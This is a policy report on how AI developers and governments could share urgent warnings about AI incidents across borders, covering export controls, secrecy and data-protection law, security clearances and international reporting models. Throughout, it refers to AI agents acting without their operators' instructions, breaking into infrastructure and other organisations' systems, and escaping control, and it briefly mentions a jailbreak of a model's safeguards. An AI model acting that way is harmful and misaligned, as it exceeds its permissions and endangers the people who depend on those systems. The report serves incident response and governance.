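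The export controls most likely to affect an AI alert are those on technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly a program that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the machine runs. A precise account of how an AI agent broke into a system could contain such technology. The control came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export rules, and security companies objected that it would stop them from helping one another. According to the official history on GovInfo, American negotiators sought changes from the other members in 2016 and 2017. The revised text excludes technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

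American rules now contain the same exclusion. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that information sent for these purposes falls into a residual category, EAR99, which needs no licence for most destinations. But the recipient must be responsible for carrying out or coordinating the response, which clearly covers a national cyber-response team but may not cover a foreign ministry. An international alerting body would be more likely to qualify if its founding document gave it a role in coordinating repairs as well as forwarding messages.

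US export rules bar companies from sending even EAR99 information to military-intelligence agencies in countries including China and Russia, so an American developer would need to know who would receive its alert in Beijing. The exclusion for incident response also covers only information, not tools. The regulations on eCFR, the government's online edition, still limit sending certain cybersecurity items to some governments during incident response. A company could probably describe an agent's methods to a Chinese response team, but it would need a licence to send the program the agent had built to control hacked machines.

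Model weights are a simpler case because a first alert doesn't have to include them. In January 2025, BIS put the weights of certain advanced closed models on its control list. The Trump administration declined to enforce the entry and formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But BIS can still control an unlisted item by writing to a single company.

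### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

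The episode began when Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud providers, warned that it had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the administration on the Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, saying the flaw had revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Anthropic said it would work with the government on foreign partners' access to Mythos, in a statement carried in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

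The government used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. It has often used such letters to block chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the letter was lawful, because a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein raises a wider possibility, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build equipment for cyberattacks. A very detailed alert could then be controlled too, although the exclusion for incident response should cover most of it.

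The letter concerned use of the models, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it stopped Anthropic from describing them to another government. It could still have hampered an emergency response, because foreign engineers at Anthropic could not have run the models to reproduce a fault. Cloud providers also now know that a single phone call to Washington about a flaw in a customer's model may get the product pulled from the market worldwide.

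A second export rule gives some cloud providers a reason to stay silent. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced American chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in China. The limit is the capacity of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Before that, BIS had advised that renting out computing was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre in Malaysia warned that a Chinese customer's AI agent had escaped, it might also reveal that it was over the limit.

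### Classified findings

Under Executive Order 13526, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. A developer's own logs normally cannot be classified unless the work was for a government contract. But officials may share classified information about an incident with a company. If CISA tells a developer that the server its AI agent contacted belongs to a foreign intelligence service, and that fact is classified, the developer can still give the Australian government the server's address from its own logs, but it cannot say who owns the server. Disclosing classified communications intelligence can bring up to ten years in prison. A company would do well to write its alert from its own records before any official briefs it.

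Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on their design no matter who produces it, unless the government has declassified it. If a model under test worked out a step in a bomb design, its developer could not describe that step to the French government, even if no American official had seen it. Lawyers have long questioned whether this rule is compatible with freedom of speech, but few companies would want to challenge the rule during an emergency. A developer could still warn, in general terms, that it was withdrawing a model because the model might reveal information about nuclear weapons.

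### Chinese law

A Chinese company has less freedom to send an alert itself. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, so even a two-line summary of a log could count. In serious cases, companies can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can close the business.

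Much depends on whether the recipient is a law-enforcement body. A foreign police force clearly is. The EU AI Office probably is too, because it can fine companies, but there is a good case that a cyber-response team that only gives technical help is not. Separate rules apply if the message contains "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. A company must submit such an export to the internet regulator for assessment, and the regulator has 45 working days to decide once it accepts the application. Since 2024 companies have been able to assume that their data is not "important" unless the authorities have said so, which helps an ordinary developer more than a power company.

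China's National Intelligence Law restricts alerts less than its reputation abroad as a general order to spy suggests. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep any such work they know about secret. A company could warn a foreign government about a runaway AI agent without breaking this article. But if state security officers were already investigating the agent, the company could not mention the investigation and might reasonably decide not to send a warning.

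China's state-secrets law is harder to plan for. Under the revised law, in force since May 2024, secrets can include matters of economic development, science and technology. Government bodies must also protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do harm if they leaked. An engineer reading the log of a failure at a state-owned grid company can't tell whether an official will later treat the log as secret. This uncertainty probably discourages companies from sending some warnings that the law allows.

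The clearest rules concern software flaws. Under Article 7 of China's 2021 provisions on vulnerabilities in network products, makers of hardware and software must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days (usually translated as 48 hours). The report covers the product, the version, the nature of the flaw and the harm it could do. Article 9, which sets conditions for publishing flaws, bars people who find a flaw from giving undisclosed details to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker.

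The ministry penalized Alibaba Cloud under this system within months. In November 2021 one of the company's engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of programs, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The warning was lawful and useful worldwide, but the ministry complained that the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it, and suspended their threat-information partnership for six months. A Chinese cloud provider that finds an agent exploiting an unknown flaw is likely to remember this and tell the ministry first.

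### Cloud customers and personal data

A cloud provider also has duties to its customers. Standard contracts usually let it disclose a customer's files only to run the service or when the law compels it, and a voluntary warning to a foreign government meets neither condition.

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to reveal the contents of what customers store. An exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury permits disclosure to a "governmental entity", but the Act defines that as an American federal, state or local body. If an agent was about to poison a reservoir in Queensland, Larkspur could use the exception to show the agent's files to the police in Ohio but not to the police in Brisbane. The Act gives names and payment records weaker protection. On the usual reading, a provider may volunteer them to a foreign government more freely than to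 an American one, because the restriction on sharing records also covers only American authorities.

Much of this problem is easy to solve because customers can consent to disclosure. A provider could add a clause to its contracts allowing it to tell the authorities of any affected country what an AI agent is doing when the agent seriously threatens others.

The EU's GDPR restricts sending personal data to other countries and to international organisations, which would include an international alerting body. Data can move freely to places whose data protection the European Commission has approved, such as Japan and the UK. Australia, India and Singapore have no such approval. The US approval covers companies that sign up to a privacy scheme, but not government agencies. Companies can rely on exceptions for important reasons of public interest or to protect someone's life, but European regulators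 interpret these narrowly, and fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. An internet address can count as personal data if someone could link it to a person, and an AI agent's logs may contain thousands of these addresses.

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data where that would conflict with European or national law, for example by exposing a customer's trade secrets. These rules restrict the evidence a provider can attach to an alert, but none of them stops it from reporting that an agent is loose.

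### Threats without a legal order

On 19 October, The Information published an interview with Emil Michael, who leads the Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited Anthropic, which he said was put under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw the jailbroken model. *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, by the Korean broadcaster SBS News, lists the options he named, from limiting technology that could help an adversary to banning foreign nationals from using a company's software.

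These remarks did not change any rules. Michael was talking about companies that refuse to cooperate with the government, and he did not say that warning a foreign government would count as refusing. An export-control letter could not easily make a plain warning illegal either, because the letter would have to treat the warning as controlled technology.

But a company can reasonably fear a power even if it doubts the legal basis. Anthropic lost its best models for more than two weeks, and a court would have taken longer to rule. The letters are also private, so other developers cannot be sure what behaviour leads to one. Michael's position makes this worse, because the official who wants to hear about incidents is also describing the punishments. A developer that discovered its agent in a Dutch hospital would probably phone Washington first and wait for a reaction before phoning The Hague.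 This pressure may speed up reports to the home government and delay reports to foreign governments.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British case shows how a request can have the same effect as an order. Since it opened in 2023, the AI Security Institute has relied on developers to share models voluntarily before release. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations.

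On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official gave two reasons: American systems should be secure before partners got the models, and "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, while the British government publicly played it down.

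The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week promoting the institute as a centre for AI safety. Australia had just disclosed the Medicare intrusion. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

It is unclear how much difference the request made. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but nobody has published its date, and Anthropic's stated reason does not mention it. Anthropic had also spent June under export controls on the model's previous version, so it may have been careful even without a request.

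The reversal came within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan announced the change the next day and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he said he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". None of these accounts describes a written agreement, so a second request could presumably end the arrangement as quickly as the first did.

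### Giving access and sending an alert

Foreign testers with access to a model can use it, sometimes for weeks and with its safeguards off. They learn what it can do and could, in principle, use it for their own purposes. An alert only describes one event. The official's argument about securing American systems first therefore applies strongly to access, but it applies to an alert only if the alert names an unrepaired flaw that American systems share.

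Companies' actions support this distinction. OpenAI told the Australian government about Medicare two weeks before the news about Britain, and no public account suggests that it needed American permission. Developers also report to the EU AI Office, a foreign authority, because European law requires it. The White House request, as reported, covered new models and did not mention incidents.

Losing access would still weaken a government's response to alerts. British testers who have already used a model know what it can do, and can judge whether a fault the developer calls minor really is. They may also find dangerous behaviour themselves, in which case the UK can give the first warning without relying on an American company.

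### A first alert that breaks none of these rules

Suppose Larkspur wants to warn Australia, and any other country at risk, about the agent in the water pumps. It could send this within an hour of understanding the problem:

| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Sender | Larkspur, case 0417, first notice, Monday 17:40 UTC, with the duty engineer's telephone number |
| Time | Agent first active in pump controls at 14:10 UTC (confirmed) |
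| Type | AI agent acting without its operator's instructions (confirmed); no human attacker found (still checking) |
| Systems at risk | Remote controls for water pumps in the United States and Australia (confirmed); similar equipment elsewhere (suspected) |
| Status | Larkspur stopped the agent at 17:05 UTC; copies may be running elsewhere (not checked) |
| Protective steps | Take pump controls off the internet, run pumps by hand, change passwords, keep all logs from Monday |

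The message contains no personal data except perhaps the engineer's own, no customer's files and nothing that would help anyone build a hacking tool. It is also precise enough for a duty officer in Brisbane to act on. Larkspur would have to leave out the following:

| Left out | Main obstacle | Who might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcripts and customers' files | Customer contracts, Stored Communications Act | Authorities covered by the customer's consent |
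| Names and individuals' internet addresses | GDPR | Authorities in the EU and approved countries |
| Working attack tools and model weights | American export controls | Recipients with a licence, where one is needed |
| Anything from a classified briefing | Secrecy laws | People whom officials approve |

Larkspur also left out the name of the pump-control program, although American law would probably let it give the name to a foreign response team. Utilities that don't know which program is affected have to disconnect all of their remote controls, so Larkspur should add the name if the recipient can keep it secret until the repair is ready. A Chinese provider would have less choice, since Article 9 may forbid it to send abroad the name of a program with an undisclosed flaw. It could still tell the program's maker, which could warn its customers in every country.

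Under Article 36, a Chinese company would need approval to send even this short message to a foreign police force or, probably, a regulator, however carefully it was worded. The Chinese authorities could approve in advance any alert that contained only these six fields. The United States would need to do less, perhaps only publish a page of BIS guidance confirming that such an alert requires no licence and that sending one will not count against the company.

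## How can governments share secret warnings with company staff?

Larkspur's alert contains only what its own engineers could see. An intelligence service might know that a foreign spy agency had planted the instructions that set the agent off, or was trying a stolen copy of the model on other pumps. If the channel carried warnings only from companies to governments, Larkspur would keep looking for a software fault while officials knew it was an attack.

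Governments sometimes spot threats that a company has missed. In June 2023 the US State Department found that someone was reading its e-mail and told Microsoft, which ran the service and had not noticed. The intruders, whom Microsoft linked to China, had got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations.

AI developers are targets too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that people will keep applying for its jobs under false identities. Anthropic can check an applicant's documents, but a security service is more likely to know that an engineer with genuine documents works for a foreign government.

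Officials may also learn about dangers by testing AI models. In June 2026 Trump asked developers to give the government early access to new models for security tests, according to CNBC. If government testers found that a model could do something dangerous, they could classify the finding, and officials might tell the developer to restrict the model without explaining why.

Clayton, who runs both the intelligence community and the Super Intelligence Force, has called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said it should keep the government informed and avoid slowing developers down, but he did not mention warning them.

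### Clearing a person and a site

American officials classify secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much harm a leak would do. To see one, a person normally needs a *security clearance* (an official decision that she can be trusted), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a work-related need to know. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor her application. She fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, investigators check her answers, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance.

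Officials reported recent waiting times for security clearances to NISPPAC (2026), a committee where federal agencies and contractors discuss the handling of secrets. For contractors' staff, the fastest 90 per cent of new Top Secret cases took between 239 and 293 days, depending on the quarter, and Secret cases took between 140 and 168. If a developer had nominated two engineers on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face announced its break-in, then at those speeds the Secret applicant would be cleared in December and the Top Secret applicant between mid-March and early May 2027.

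Clearances used to take longer. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), one speaker recalled a backlog of as many as 750,000 investigations after a data breach in 2014, when a Top Secret clearance took about two years on average. But reformers had aimed for an average below 80 days, according to WaterISAC's *Security Clearance Process Overhaul to Debut Soon*, and waits are still far longer than that. About 98 per cent of applications succeed, so nearly everyone who waits is eventually cleared. Officials can grant interim clearances sooner.

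The company's site also needs approval to hold secret documents, and an agency or contractor must again act as sponsor. The company then signs a security agreement, appoints a security officer, gets its top managers cleared and discloses its foreign ownership and ties. Industry members of NISPPAC complained that one question on the disclosure form, about agreements with foreign persons, takes months of internal coordination to answer. An AI developer with foreign investors and customers in a hundred countries would find it harder to answer than most companies. Industry members also said that accrediting secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at one accrediting organisation.

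Smaller firms may not need to build their own secure systems. Congress created a pilot that lets small defence contractors and universities do secret work on a provider's approved systems. A similar arrangement would help a start-up that needed one classified briefing a year.

### The programme for infrastructure firms

Most clearances go to people who work for the government or its contractors. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security set up a programme for everyone else who protects critical infrastructure. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) describes the procedure:

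1. A federal official nominates someone, usually for a Secret clearance, on a form that asks for the person's job, the reason for the request and whether she is a US citizen.
2. An assistant secretary approves or rejects the nomination.
3. If it goes ahead, security staff collect her date of birth and social security number, and she completes the background questionnaire and gives fingerprints.
4. Investigators and security officials handle the case in the usual way.

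An earlier version, DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment*, limits the programme to sector leaders, infrastructure owners or executives with the authority to make changes, and subject-matter experts. A night-shift engineer who could shut an agent down might qualify only in the expert category.

The programme is small. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) cut the estimate of yearly applicants from 660 to 550. At that rate, it would take about 575 years to clear one person at each of the 316,244 organisations that CISA's proposed incident-reporting rule would cover. Most of these organisations do not need secret information, but the programme could not expand quickly in an emergency.

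A related programme shares classified cyber information with employees of firms such as banks and power plants, according to eCFR. Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* (2020) assigns most of the security officer's responsibilities to Homeland Security, which spares the company much of the paperwork. U.S. Code's *6 U.S.C. § 662 (Clearances)* opens applications to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which may not include AI developers, and to "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". The Homeland Security secretary could therefore start nominating AI engineers without first designating their employers.

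### Briefings, extracts and secondments

Officials have faster ways to pass on a secret.

| Method | How it works | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time briefing | Officials tell a few people without clearances, who promise to keep the secret | Hours to days | The listeners usually cannot repeat it to colleagues |
| Declassified extract | An agency writes a version without its sources and methods | Hours to weeks | Readers cannot judge the evidence |
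| Secondment | Company staff work part-time in a government centre | Immediate, once the person is cleared | Few people, often present only one day in several |

The president's order on classified information, Executive Order 13526, allows a one-time briefing in an emergency, when officials must respond to an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland. They have to limit how much they disclose and to how many people. The FBI did something similar in the spring of 2013, during a campaign of attacks on American banks' websites. It gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a secret video conference about who was behind the attacks.

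An intelligence agency prepares a *declassified extract* by removing whatever would reveal how it got the information. American analysts call this a "tearline" because they used to print the releasable part below a line where the reader could tear the page. The extract can go out the same day if analysts write it along with the secret report. Otherwise, when a request comes in, somebody has to find the original analyst and get a second approval.

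Governments can second company staff to the agencies that hold the secrets. In Britain's Industry 100 scheme, employees of private firms work at the NCSC, the national cybersecurity agency, for between one day a week and one day a month while their employers keep paying them, according to ITPro's *Inside the NCSC’s plan to create a national threat tracking A-Team*. NCSC says 43 people joined in the year to October 2025, bringing the total to 160, and that all of them need Security Check clearance, the main British clearance for regular access to secret material. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that staff of competing companies work there side by side on neutral territory.

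An AI engineer on such a scheme could recognise something in a secret report that no intelligence analyst would, such as behaviour typical of her company's model. She would still need permission to tell her employer. She might also be away when the report arrived, since someone who serves one day a month is absent on about 95 per cent of working days.

### What did audits find?

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed private-sector members of infrastructure councils. Ninety-eight per cent expected timely threat information they could act on, but 27 per cent said they were getting it. The survey is old, but in 2023 GAO was still recommending better ways to measure whether government sharing worked.

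In 2011, the Pentagon tested whether secret information was better than what companies already had. The NSA gave internet providers secret technical traces of attacks, which they used to protect defence contractors. According to The Washington Post, evaluators from Carnegie Mellon University found that only two of the 52 detected cases of malicious activity were found using NSA data that the companies did not already have.

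Homeland Security later offered a similar service to other sectors, but its inspector general found that only about 40 organisations were taking part in May 2014. Manual reviews had also made the quality of the information uneven. Still, the design protects customers without revealing the secret to them, so they need no clearance.

This evidence weakens the case for giving security clearances to large numbers of people. It is less relevant to attacks on AI laboratories, where intercepted messages might reveal a spy agency's interest in a company's model long before there is any trace of it on the company's network. Two useful warnings out of 52 could also be very valuable if they concerned stolen model weights. For routine threats, DHS's own account is consistent with the audits, since the department says the vast majority of what it shares with companies is unclassified.

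### What AI companies had by late 2026

Several developers have recruited people with experience in intelligence and security agencies. Constantin, relaying the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that its security chief, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to monitor internal risks, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. These people know whom to call, but former officials do not automatically keep access to classified information. Contractors told NISPPAC in March that they had received no guidance on executive orders removing clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards.

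Some staff at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI probably already have security clearances, because the Pentagon gave each company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. But a clearance obtained for a contract does not entitle the holder to see unrelated secret warnings.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, and that lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc". The Super Intelligence Force is also supposed to reach out to AI companies and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). No public document describes a standing arrangement for giving AI developers classified warnings, although the secret work may include one. Clayton could do a good deal himself, because his office sets policy on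 security clearances. A proposed policy on clearing company managers had been in development for more than three years when officials discussed it in March.

### Why AI firms are a hard case

Many of the people a developer would want to receive secret warnings are not American. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had in the United States. Some have since become citizens. The rest can get only limited access, for special reasons, and only to secrets that the United States could release to their own country. Britain's rules might suit laboratories better. ITPro reports that a threat-tracking group related to Industry 100 requires five years' residence, which a foreign engineer could meet.

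An employee with a security clearance may still be unable to act on a secret warning. For example, officials might tell a developer's security chief that a foreign service has tampered with a software component used in training. She can order her engineers to replace it but cannot tell them why. The engineers can find nothing wrong with the component, and replacing it would stop a training run that costs millions of dollars a day, so they will reasonably object. If she insists, they may guess the secret, and if she gives in, the component stays in use despite the briefing. She should therefore ask during the briefing what she may tell the people who will do the work.

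The other risk is favouritism. A company needs a federal sponsor to get anyone cleared, and officials are most likely to sponsor companies they already know. The largest developers would then get warnings that a start-up or an open-source project would not. A list of frontier developers would have left out Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. The government already has trouble explaining a similar choice. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty over its "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected companies early access to advanced models. A White House official told CNBC in July that cooperation was voluntary and that developers still decided on their own releases. A short list may be justified, since secrets are easier to keep among fewer people, but the government could publish the criteria for joining it.

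### Secrets in an international body

Under *originator control*, the government that produced a secret decides who else may see it. If the NSA learned of a plot against the French developer Mistral AI and told French intelligence, the French would need American permission before warning Mistral. Governments would share much less without this rule, because an agency that can't control who sees a report may lose the source behind it.

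The more countries' secrets a warning contains, the more likely it is that at least one country will refuse to release its part. Suppose a warning combines secrets from three countries, and each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to release them within a day. The chance that all three agree in time is 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and with eight countries it falls to 43 per cent. The staff of an international alerting body would also come from many countries, some of them rivals, and few governments would accept one another's clearances.

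Originator control constrained the International Atomic Energy Agency during its investigation of Iran. Member states had given the agency documents about suspected weapons research, and inspectors needed Iran to respond to them. In May 2008 the agency reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Iran called the evidence fabricated, and the agency could not show Iran all of it.

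### What an unclassified notice can do

Officials can avoid much of this by telling companies what to do and leaving out how they know. The same invented threat might produce three messages:

| Version | Wording | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Secret report | Intercepted messages show that a foreign service has recruited a night technician at a data centre and will copy a model's weights on Thursday | Cleared staff who need to know |
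| Declassified extract | A foreign state plans to copy a frontier model's weights this week with inside help | Named security managers |
| Action notice | By 18:00 UTC on Wednesday, require two people to approve any copy of model weights, block large outbound transfers and review building access since 1 November | Anyone who has to act, in any country |

Governments already send notices of this kind. In 2023 CISA warned organisations more than 1,200 times that criminals had apparently entered their networks and were preparing to lock their files. When the target was abroad, it worked through that country's cyber-response team. In May 2023 five governments jointly described how hackers linked to China had got into American infrastructure using tools already installed on the machines. There was little malicious software to search for, so the governments listed commands that defenders could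 look for in their logs. A notice about a runaway AI agent could also list commands to look for.

An international body that circulated only action notices would not need to hold any secrets. Member states could agree in advance that certain instructions, such as changing passwords or disconnecting a type of equipment, can always be shared without the originator's consent. China and the United States could both accept a notice without revealing anything to each other.

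The notices have weaknesses. The notice in the table might alert the technician, so officials would sometimes have to word it more vaguely or send it only hours before the theft. Attackers could forge a notice to make a hospital disconnect its own equipment, so recipients need a known number to call to check that a notice is real. An engineer who has stopped two training runs for no visible reason may ignore the third request. Officials could make that less likely by including their level of confidence and an expiry date in each notice, and by explaining later, once the source was safe, whether the threat had been real.

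## Should companies report directly to an international body or through their home government?

A body that circulates action notices has to get its facts from someone. A company that discovers an AI emergency could send them by any of three routes:

- On the *home-government route*, the company tells its home government, which tells the international body, which warns other countries.
- On the *direct route*, the company tells the international body itself.
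- In a *joint report*, the company sends one message to its home government and the body at the same time.

The choice matters most when an official who must pass the report on is slow or has a reason to withhold it. Governments have already faced this choice with nuclear accidents, epidemics and ships in distress, and they decided differently each time.

### Calling governments one at a time

No international body existed to receive these reports in 2026, so companies used none of these routes and contacted governments individually. Singapore tried harder than most to speed this up. In October its coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others at a cybersecurity conference. He and ministers from other countries asked them for "full transparency immediately", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency*.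 He said the companies had shown a cooperative attitude but that the talks were still a work in progress.

A week earlier, another minister had told Singapore's parliament that government agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026). That is weak reassurance, since Australia's government could have said the same all summer while the evidence of the Medicare intrusion was in OpenAI's logs.

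OpenAI replied on 15 October. According to The Straits Times, Lehane promised immediate notice but set no deadline. He said OpenAI would support reporting laws and, eventually, international standards, with each government free to set its own time limit. When OpenAI's agents have entered an organisation's systems, the organisation decides whether to be named. If it chooses not to be, OpenAI publishes only a general account. That is fair to the victim, but it may not tell others with the same software that they are at risk.

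On 14 October, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry that covers model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The published accounts mention no deadline and no definition of an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February. The ministry would therefore have to avoid sharing any alert with the fund.

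Australia is considering a legal duty to report instead of relying on companies' promises. The duty could cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome such a law, and conceded that notifying is currently at their discretion.

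Separate arrangements with each government could work for a few countries. But if ten developers each had one with 100 governments, there would be 1,000 to keep up to date, each with its own forms and telephone numbers. A single body would need 110 contacts, one for each developer and government. Separate arrangements also favour countries with something to offer the companies. Singapore's ministers can get meetings with the companies' executives, but Malawi's probably can't.

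### How nuclear operators report

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident almost 68 hours later, after radiation alarms at a Swedish power station had prompted questions from Stockholm. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify without delay any countries that a release might affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which then informs its members. Each state names a contact point for these messages.

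Plant operators have no role in the convention. An operator reports to its national regulator, and the state decides whether the accident could affect another country. This makes sense for nuclear power, because the state licenses the plant, can send inspectors into it and would have to evacuate nearby towns.

The United States has far less control over its AI developers. Lee and Hedlin argue that the US-China incident line is weak because companies do not give governments the information, and the same problem affects all reporting through home governments. Their commentary, published by Delo, also compares the annual budgets of the official testing centres, which are about $15 million for the American one and nearly $90 million for the British one. If a developer did report to Washington, officials might have little choice but to pass on the company's own account.

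The convention also has no remedy for a state that fails to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The French radiation-protection institute IRSN concluded that it had most likely come from between the Volga and the Urals, but the Russian nuclear company Rosatom denied any accident, and no state notified the IAEA that it was the source. Other countries could at least detect the release in their own air. A runaway AI agent may leave no evidence abroad except some odd entries in a victim's logs, so a government that suppressed an AI alert would be much less likely to be found out.

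Nuclear operators also have their own channel, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators from both sides of the Cold War founded in Moscow in 1989. Every organisation that runs a commercial nuclear power plant now belongs, including those in Russia and China. Members report faults to one another so that others can check their own plants, and they send teams of engineers to inspect one another's sites. WANO does not replace the state's duty to notify, and it keeps its reports confidential.

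Nuclear operators had a strong motive to join the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), because an accident at one plant can turn voters against all of them. Anthropic told investors that AI incidents pose a similar risk to AI developers. But the Frontier Model Forum, the closest AI equivalent to WANO, has six members, all American. A body like WANO would also need the Chinese developers and the cloud providers that host their models.

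### How the WHO hears about outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) also once depended on states, and its rules obliged them to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In November 2002 a new disease, later called SARS, appeared in Guangdong, China. The WHO's Beijing office heard of it on 10 February 2003, in an e-mail about a strange contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in a week. China's health ministry reported about 300 cases and five deaths the next day.

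Under Article 9 of the International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005, the WHO may consider reports from anyone, including a doctor, a newspaper or a company. Before acting on a report, it must consult the country where the event is reportedly happening and try to verify the report with it. The WHO may keep the source confidential only with good reason. Article 10 gives the country 24 hours to send a first reply. If the country turns down an offer of help, the WHO may still share what it knows with other states when the risk is great enough.

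The new rules' hardest test began on 31 December 2019, when WHO staff noticed a statement about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission and the organisation's monitoring system picked up a report from ProMED, a disease-alert service. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January 2020, received an answer on 3 January and informed all its member states on 5 January. It could ask without anyone's permission, but it depended on China for the facts, and China took about twice as long to answer as the rules allow.

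An AI body could copy Article 9, but it would first have to decide which state should verify a report. In an outbreak, that is the country with the patients. When Larkspur's agent locked storage volumes in the four-country example, the agent belonged to a customer of an American cloud provider, but the harm was in Germany, India, Australia and China. The American government would be best placed to get Larkspur's logs, and the Australian government could ask the hospital whether it had lost its records. The body should ask both, because if the American government refused to confirm the alert, confirmation from Australia would still establish that something was wrong.

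Article 9 also requires states to inform the WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of certain health risks outside their territory, a rule that fits AI well. An equivalent for AI would require the United States to pass on a warning from Larkspur even if nobody in America had been harmed.

### How ships call for help

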